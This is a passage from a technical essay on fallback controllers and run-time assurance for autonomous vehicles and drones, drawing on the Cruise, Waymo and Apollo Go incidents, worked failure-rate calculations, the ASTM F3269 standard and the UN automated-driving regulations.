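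Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate the crash and published Exponent's findings in January 2024, with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. The software responded to that kind of collision by pulling the car out of traffic, when the car should have stayed where it was. A side camera showed the pedestrian's legs after the impact, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. The car stopped again only after it registered a fault in the movement of its wheels, one of which was turning against her leg.

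The fallback started when it was supposed to, but the software chose the wrong manoeuvre. Pulling over, unlike staying still, is safe only if the path is clear, including the space under the car. After a collision with something the software cannot identify, even a small chance that a person is trapped can make staying still the better choice. Suppose a car standing in the lane has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a second crash about as harmful as dragging a trapped person, and pulling over removes this risk. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that someone is trapped is below 1 in 1,000.

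California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. It cited the danger to the public and found that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond after a collision. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. There has been only one such collision, which is too little data to confirm the estimate.

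### The same request from many cars

Engineers usually assess a fallback one machine at a time, which can mislead them about a fleet. Suppose each of 800 cars spends a thousandth of its time stopped in a fallback, independently of the others. On average, 0.8 cars are stopped at any moment, and the chance of finding ten or more stopped together is about 1 in 70 million. But all the cars run the same software and may meet the same disturbance, which can stop many of them at once.

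Jacobs, in *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark*, reports that a substation fire cut power to more than 130,000 customers in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Traffic lights failed across the city, and groups of Waymo cars stood motionless at junctions. Waymo, which had more than 800 cars in the Bay Area, temporarily suspended its service.

Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, according to an explanation the company published a few days later. It said the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but had sometimes also asked a remote worker to confirm that they could proceed. According to the company, the power cut caused a surge in these requests, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

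Such a queue can grow quickly. In an invented example, suppose a fleet has 800 cars that each normally send one request every ten hours, and four workers who each answer a request in 30 seconds. The fleet sends 80 requests an hour and the workers can answer 480, so they are idle most of the time. During a power cut, a moving car might meet ten dark signals an hour and request confirmation at one of them. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 800 requests an hour. The queue therefore grows until about 320 cars are stopped, waiting for answers, because the other 480 send only as many requests as the workers can answer. Each request then takes about 40 minutes to be answered.

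Seven workers could answer 840 requests an hour and would prevent the queue. If the cars requested confirmation at every dark signal, Waymo would need 67 workers. Making the cars depend less on confirmation is therefore much cheaper than keeping enough staff for a rare surge. After the power cut, Waymo announced a change of this kind, giving its cars information about outages so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller.

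### The mass stop in Wuhan

Another mass stop occurred in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service halted in traffic. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026), police put the number at more than 100, gave the preliminary cause as a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries. 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) reports that Apollo Go had about 400 cars in the city, so roughly a quarter of the local fleet stopped.

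Some of the cars were stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. Passengers could open the doors from the inside, but some were afraid to get out. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that people stayed inside for nearly two hours. One passenger's screen displayed a message that staff would arrive in about five minutes. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that, according to this passenger, nobody had come after ten minutes.

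The cause remains uncertain. A commentary published a hundred days later, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), attributes the stop to lost communication between the cars and Baidu's cloud, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" of stopping on the spot. It also mentions several rear-end collisions, but gives no source for either claim. In early September, FintecDaily reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or its corrections, although city officials had promised in April to publish their findings.

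If the commentary is right, each car may have followed its fallback rule correctly, but stopping at once would have been a poor response to this fault. Losing the connection does not disable a car's cameras or steering, so it could still look for the side of the road. Because the cars shared a connection, its loss would have stopped them everywhere and also cut off the remote help that stopped cars need. 凤凰网 adds that a draft national standard from June requires the car's own system to handle such a loss of communication.

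Baidu's Apollo Go service in Wuhan stayed closed for about four months. In early August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that passengers could call cars again in three of the city's districts.

### Waymo's recalls over floods and closed lanes

American manufacturers have to report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the reports. The manufacturers write the descriptions themselves, so these are not investigators' findings. Waymo's reports for 2026 describe several dangers that should have made a car stop, turn away or stay where it was.

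| Danger | Incidents | Did the software recognise it? | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded road, 20 April | 1 | Yes, as potentially impassable | Slowed down and drove on |
| Freeway construction in Phoenix, 11 and 19 April | 6 | No | Drove past ramp closure signs |
| Freeway construction in the Bay Area, 18 May | 7 | Not clear | Drove between cones into closed lanes |
| Closed freeway lanes, 1 October to 9 November | 11 | Not correctly in at least 8 | Entered closed lanes |
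| Officer directing traffic, May | 1 | Yes, until other vehicles hid the officer | Stopped, then moved off and collided |

A Waymo car's response to a flooded road is the clearest case of a fallback that should have been stronger. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car was empty and on a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, but only slowed down. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt. Waymo defined the defect as slowing without stopping, and recalled 3,791 vehicles.

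A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a wet road needs about 40 metres to stop from 40 miles an hour. The report omits the distance at which the car detected the water, so it does not establish whether the car could have stopped in time. It also leaves the cause field blank. One plausible explanation is a trade-off over false alarms, because most water on a road is shallow and stopping on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision.

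Waymo's immediate remedy was to keep cars off fast roads where and when the risk of flooding was high. This limits where and when the cars drive but does not improve how they respond to water. In its reply, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not supplied a final remedy and required an amended report.

Heavy rain flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that cars stopped in or near the water and blocked other traffic, and that Waymo paused its service in the city. A car that stops in floodwater may be no safer than one that drives through slowly. The car should stop or turn round before it reaches the water, which requires earlier detection or a warning from weather data.

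A fallback was just as necessary in the construction zones, but in many cases nothing triggered it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) states that the six cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. These were missed alarms, so even a perfect fallback would not have started. According to the report, the software in the seven Bay Area cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. The report does not state how many cars each cause affected. Where the software did recognise the zone, the alarm was present but another rule outweighed it.

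Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles and had updated all its driverless cars by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better and gives them higher priority. It slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, which is a partial fallback for uncertain cases. Waymo also enabled more remote assistance for cars that enter these zones.

The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* adds that on 6 November Waymo had tightened the limits on where its cars could operate, so the last three entries happened despite the new limits. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the 11 cases.

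Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that California's regulator found Waymo's freeway service posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars had repeatedly entered zones with workers present. Two incidents led to the ban. One involved three cars in a construction zone on 5 November, and in the other, a day later, a car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The ban took effect on 11 November, and Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market the same day.

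The available figures do not show whether the summer update reduced the problem, because they leave out the distance driven on freeways before and after it. Of the 24 entries in spring and autumn, 15 happened on three days: 19 April, 18 May and 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so an operator could close a stretch of road to the whole fleet as soon as one car enters it wrongly, provided that somebody notices the first entry.

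Waymo had said in August that its validation layer monitored every proposed trajectory. If the layer was active in these cars, it either accepted the paths into the closed lanes or failed to correct them in time. It could easily have accepted them if it relied on the same faulty recognition of cones and signs, but Waymo's published descriptions don't show which happened.

### Stops that ended too early

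Before the collision at the junction, the Waymo car had begun its fallback correctly by stopping when an officer signalled it to. According to Tiền Phong, crossing vehicles then hid the officer from the car's sensors. When the junction cleared, the car moved off without permission and hit a vehicle that emerged from behind the obstruction. Waymo found that the software did not reliably retain the instruction to stop while the officer was out of sight.

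The car's state should have included a memory of the officer's last signal. Without it, a junction with a hidden officer looks the same to the car as one with no officer. The car's rule for moving off should have required a new signal, or good evidence that the officer had left. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed its update for this problem on 6 November.

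An earlier Waymo recall concerned cars that stopped for school buses and then moved off too soon. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a correction to how the software prioritized moving out of other vehicles' way. It lists 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 and no collisions. Waymo installed the correction in November 2025.

A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the remedy had worked. The Straits Times reports that the inquiry covers nearly 3,000 cars and that most of the violations happened after Waymo declared the remedy complete.

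## How much safety a fallback adds

Recall reports describe fallbacks that failed or never started, but manufacturers file no report when a fallback prevents a crash. Engineers therefore have to estimate the net benefit from how often the learned policy, the coverage test and the fallback policy each fail.

### An illustrative calculation

As an invented example, suppose a machine completes 10,000 episodes, such as trips or flights, and 200 of them enter uncovered states. The learned policy fails in 30 per cent of those 200 episodes and in 0.1 per cent of the other 9,800. Without a fallback, there are about 70 failures (60 + 9.8).

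Engineers then add a coverage test and a fallback policy. The test catches 90 per cent of the uncovered episodes and raises false alarms in 1 per cent of the covered ones. The fallback takes over at every alarm and fails 5 per cent of the time. The table shows where the failures occur and what happens when one number changes.

| Controller | Uncovered, caught | Uncovered, missed | Covered, false alarm | Covered, no alarm | Total failures |
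|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | – | 60.0 | – | 9.8 | 69.8 |
| With test and fallback | 9.0 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 29.6 |
| Test catches 99% | 9.9 | 0.6 | 4.9 | 9.7 | 25.1 |
| Fallback fails 2.5% of the time | 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.5 | 9.7 | 22.7 |
| False alarms in 10% of covered episodes | 9.0 | 6.0 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 72.8 |

The fallback cuts failures by more than half. A third of the remaining failures happen in covered episodes without an alarm, where only an override or a better learned policy could prevent them.

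Halving the fallback's failure rate helps slightly more than raising detection to 99 per cent, because the fallback also runs during false alarms. If false alarms occur in 10 per cent of covered episodes, the machine fails more often than it would with no fallback, because the test sends 980 of those episodes to a fallback that fails in them 50 times as often as the learned policy would.

Let N be the number of episodes, u the uncovered share, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The learned policy fails at a rate of $\ell_u$ in uncovered episodes and $\ell_c$ in covered ones, and the fallback fails at a rate of b. The number of failures prevented is then

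$$N\bigl[\,u\,d\,(\ell_u - b) \;-\; (1-u)\,f\,(b - \ell_c)\,\bigr].$$

The first term is the number of failures that correct alarms prevent, 45 in the example, and the second is the number that false alarms cause, 4.8. The fallback has no net benefit once the false-alarm rate reaches about 9.4 per cent.

A stricter threshold usually raises both detection and false alarms. In this example, going from 90 to 99 per cent detection prevents 4.5 failures, but each extra percentage point of false alarms adds 4.8. Total failures therefore rise slightly if the stricter threshold doubles the false-alarm rate from 1 to 2 per cent. The nearest-neighbour detector in Zhang's electricity tests raised false alarms in 6 per cent of familiar episodes when set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones. Those rates would give about 51 failures here.

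A fallback can also stop being worthwhile as the learned policy improves. Suppose engineers collect more data and only 20 episodes in 10,000 are still uncovered. The learned policy alone would fail about 16 times. Adding the same test and fallback would slightly increase the number of failures, though it would still be about 16, because the false alarms would cause as many failures as before and the correct alarms would prevent only 4.5.

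These results assume that the fallback fails equally often after correct and false alarms. Many fallbacks fail less often from ordinary states, where false alarms occur. If this one failed only 0.5 per cent of the time after a false alarm, even a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would leave the total at about 29. Engineers should therefore measure the two failure rates separately.

### When the parts fail together

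The calculation also assumes that the test is no more likely to miss the episodes in which the learned policy fails than the ones in which it succeeds. Suppose that in 20 of the 200 uncovered episodes, the camera freezes on its last good picture. The picture looks familiar, so the test raises no alarm, and the learned policy fails every time because it acts on old information. The test detects the other 180 uncovered episodes, and the learned policy would fail in 40 of them.

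The measured rates are the same as before, with the learned policy failing in 30 per cent of uncovered episodes, the test catching 90 per cent of them, and the fallback failing after 5 per cent of alarms. But all 20 missed episodes now end in failure instead of 6, which raises total failures from about 30 to about 44. A test that detected the frozen picture would not help if the fallback used the same camera.

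Common-cause failures, in which one fault disables several systems at once, weaken the argument for adding a second fallback. Two fallbacks that each fail 5 per cent of the time would both fail in 0.25 per cent of handovers if their failures were independent. If a fifth of each fallback's failures come from a shared cause, such as a loss of power to the steering, both fail in about 1.2 per cent of handovers, nearly five times as often.

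The shared part may be something other than a sensor, such as a map. If the map lacks a new construction site, the learned policy may plan a path through the site, a test that relies on the map raises no alarm, and the fallback may pull over onto a closed hard shoulder. Two other common causes of failure in the tank were a process model that omitted the leak and training runs that the learned policy shared with its safety critic.

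Engineers can look for common causes of failure by disabling one shared part at a time. They might freeze the camera, delete a road from the map or add a leak to the simulated tank, then record whether the test still raises an alarm and whether the fallback still works. This method finds common causes only among the shared parts that somebody has listed.

### How many trials a low failure rate requires

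A state is usually uncovered because engineers have little data on it, so they also have few tests of the fallback there. The machine's operating record can make the fallback look more reliable in these states than it is, because the record also includes false alarms. In the example, the fallback takes over 278 times in 10,000 episodes, and 98 of those are false alarms. If it fails in 20 per cent of the uncovered episodes and 0.5 per cent of the false alarms, its overall failure rate is 13 per cent. If the false-alarm rate then rises to 10 per cent, the overall failure rate drops to 3.5 per cent, although the fallback is no better at handling uncovered states.

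To support a claim about those states, engineers need enough trials that start from them. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p, this chance must be at most 5 per cent, which gives

$$n \;\ge\; \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \;\approx\; \frac{3}{p}.$$

The last column of the next table shows how many ordinary episodes would produce that many correct alarms, at the example's rate of 180 in 10,000.

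| Claim: fallback fails in fewer than | Trials needed, all without failure | Ordinary episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of uncovered episodes | 59 | About 3,300 |
| 1% | 299 | About 16,600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 166,000 |

A fallback will pass such a test reliably only if its true failure rate is far below the limit being tested. For an 80 per cent chance of completing 59 trials without a failure, the true rate must be about 0.4 per cent, less than a tenth of the 5 per cent limit that the trials establish. If one trial fails, the engineers need 93 trials in total to support the same claim.

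Any one kind of trigger is much rarer than uncovered states as a whole. If a certain kind of collision happens once in 10 million miles, engineers would need about 3 billion miles of driving to show that the fallback responds wrongly in fewer than 1 per cent of cases. The 200 million miles that Waymo reported in 2026 would contain about 20 such collisions.

Engineers therefore trigger the fallback deliberately, on a test track or in simulation. A simulator can run 299 camera freezes in an afternoon, but the formula requires independent trials drawn from the conditions the claim covers. Running the same fault at the same junction 299 times with different traffic gives good evidence about that fault at that junction, but very little about other faults. A mistake in the simulator can also affect many trials at once, which is another common cause.

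### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

Run-time assurance means limiting the behaviour of an unverified component while it operates, instead of verifying the component in advance. The standards organisation ASTM describes how to do this in its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). ASTM wrote the standard mainly for drones, but it applies to any "complex function", including a neural network, that has not gone through the usual aerospace assurance process.

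The design resembles the Simplex architecture. A safety monitor switches to the fallback, which ASTM calls the recovery function, at a set threshold. The predefined bounds are wider than this threshold, and if the aircraft crosses them, the run-time assurance system has failed.

The monitor, the switch and the recovery function all need evidence that they meet a level of rigour set by a safety assessment. An unverified neural network therefore could not serve as the recovery function, however well it performed in trials.

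ASTM also requires designers to calculate where the protection works. Let $D_{M_j}$ be the operating conditions in which designers can show that monitor j detects misbehaviour, and $D_{RF_i}$ those in which recovery function i can keep the aircraft safe. The protected region is

$$D_{RTA} = \Bigl(\bigcup_i D_{RF_i}\Bigr) \cap \Bigl(\bigcup_j D_{M_j}\Bigr).$$

Suppose a drone's monitor detects obstacles reliably only in daylight, and its fallback can land the drone only in winds below 12 metres a second. Designers may then rely on the system only when both conditions hold. ASTM calls this range of conditions the "coverage" of the monitor and fallback. Elsewhere in this discussion, coverage refers to the learned policy's training.

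With several recovery functions, the formula counts a condition as protected if any of them works in it. The monitor must still choose the right one, so ASTM requires a priority scheme and suggests choosing the function with the lowest risk.

Designers must account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. If a drone flying at 15 metres a second needs 0.2 seconds to detect a problem, 0.1 to select a recovery function, 0.3 to initialise it and 0.1 to switch, it covers 10.5 metres before it begins to brake. The switch must not cause harmful jolts, and the recovery function's output must be ready when the monitor selects it.

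ASTM treats false alarms less strictly. It recommends, but does not require, that designers set the threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate and record that rate in the aircraft's specification. The standard gives no figure. In the example above, the false-alarm rate alone determined whether the fallback reduced failures or increased them.

The monitor and the recovery function could also fail from a common cause, because both get their data from the input manager. ASTM addresses this by requiring the input manager to check all data for consistency. A tank gauge stuck at 40 cubic metres would pass a simple range check. But with the pump off, the level should fall by 10 cubic metres an hour on average, so a reading that has not changed for three hours reveals the fault. This check needs a correct model of how the readings should change, and an error in that model would affect both the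 monitor and the recovery function.

When ASTM developed this edition, aviation authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, one of whom works for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explained the reasons for the revision in a separate paper. An FAA employee's participation does not mean the FAA has given its approval, and a manufacturer that follows the standard still has to convince the authority that certifies its aircraft.

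### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules approved two texts on automated driving. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* explains that UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement whose members, including the EU, Japan and South Korea, recognise each other's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada. It is a model for national rules and is not binding by itself.

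The parties to the 1958 agreement can still block Regulation No. 185 after the June vote. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave them six months to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than one-fifth of them do. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* puts the number of parties at 62, so 13 objections would stop it. That seems unlikely, because more than half of the parties took part in the vote and all of those voted in favour. The secretary of the responsible working party expects the regulation to take effect in January 2027.

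Adopting the regulation is voluntary in practice for the United States. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement should start a process to adopt some or all of the text, but it can decline if it explains why in writing. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) notes that no U.S. federal safety rule for automated driving systems was in force in May. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles.

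The UN texts require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence, instead of passing a fixed list of tests. The authority or an assessor reviews the safety case. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles on the road and report significant safety events.

The UN texts, like SAE's levels 3 and 4, distinguish systems that rely on a person as the fallback from systems that do not. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* says that a system with a "fallback user" must verify that this person is ready before handing over control. If the person does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

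*UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, published by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes the regulation's paragraphs on evidence. Manufacturers must explain how they chose their test scenarios, including those in which the system must start a fallback response. They must also state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to judge whether the tests cover the operating conditions and their boundaries. Assessors then consider simulation, track and road tests together.

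These paragraphs address the shortage of tests in the states that trigger a fallback, since a manufacturer can't rely only on miles of ordinary driving. But the manufacturer sets its own targets, and there is no maximum rate for missed alarms, false alarms or failed fallbacks. Two manufacturers could comply with very different numbers of fallback trials, and much will depend on how strictly the assessors question them.

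The rules for reporting failures could also make fallbacks look better than they are. In April 2026, SAE proposed a change to the regulation's text on vehicles that fail to reach a mitigated risk condition. According to SAE's *ADS* (2026), the regulation does not require a report when a vehicle reaches that condition but stops in an unsafe place, or when it has conflicts with other traffic on the way. On that reading, a robotaxi that stops in the middle lane of a ring road, as some did in Wuhan, would not count as a failure in this category.

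Suppose the example's fallback fails to stop the vehicle in 5 per cent of handovers and stops it somewhere dangerous in another 10 per cent. A calculation using only the reported failures would give about 30 failures in 10,000 episodes. Including the dangerous stops gives about 57, which removes most of the fallback's apparent benefit.

China's new mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, if the user of a level 3 car does not take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. The standard applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

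### What engineers still have to verify

The main argument for this approach is that a simple fallback is much easier to verify than a neural network. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture around it keeps this from affecting safety. Ideally, engineers would prove the architecture correct with formal methods.

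ASTM adds that designers can update the complex function after certification with little rework. This works well if they have proved the recovery function safe throughout its region, because the proof doesn't depend on how the aircraft got there. The advantage is weaker if they have only measured its failure rate in trials, because a retrained policy hands over control in different states, where the old rate may not apply.

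The objection is that verification becomes easier only for the fallback, while the monitor and the handover become critical to safety. In the example, a fallback that never failed would still leave about 16 failures in 10,000 episodes. Six would come from missed alarms and the rest from covered episodes in which nothing triggered the fallback. The handover can also fail. If 2 per cent of the 278 handovers went wrong, that would add about five failures to the original total of 30.

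How serious the objection is depends on what the monitor has to detect. One of ASTM's examples is a system that prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. The US Air Force uses a version of it on its F-16s. The pilot is the unverified component, and when a collision with the ground is imminent, an autopilot takes over until the aircraft is heading clear of the terrain. The monitor needs little more than the aircraft's position and motion, a terrain map and a model of the escape manoeuvre, and engineers can check each of these separately.

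A robotaxi's monitor is harder to verify if it has to recognise a closed lane from a row of cones. Recognising cones is a task for a neural network, so engineers face much the same problem verifying the monitor as they do verifying the learned policy. They can still verify simpler checks, such as whether the car can stop before the nearest detected obstacle, but a car can pass that check while driving into an empty closed lane.
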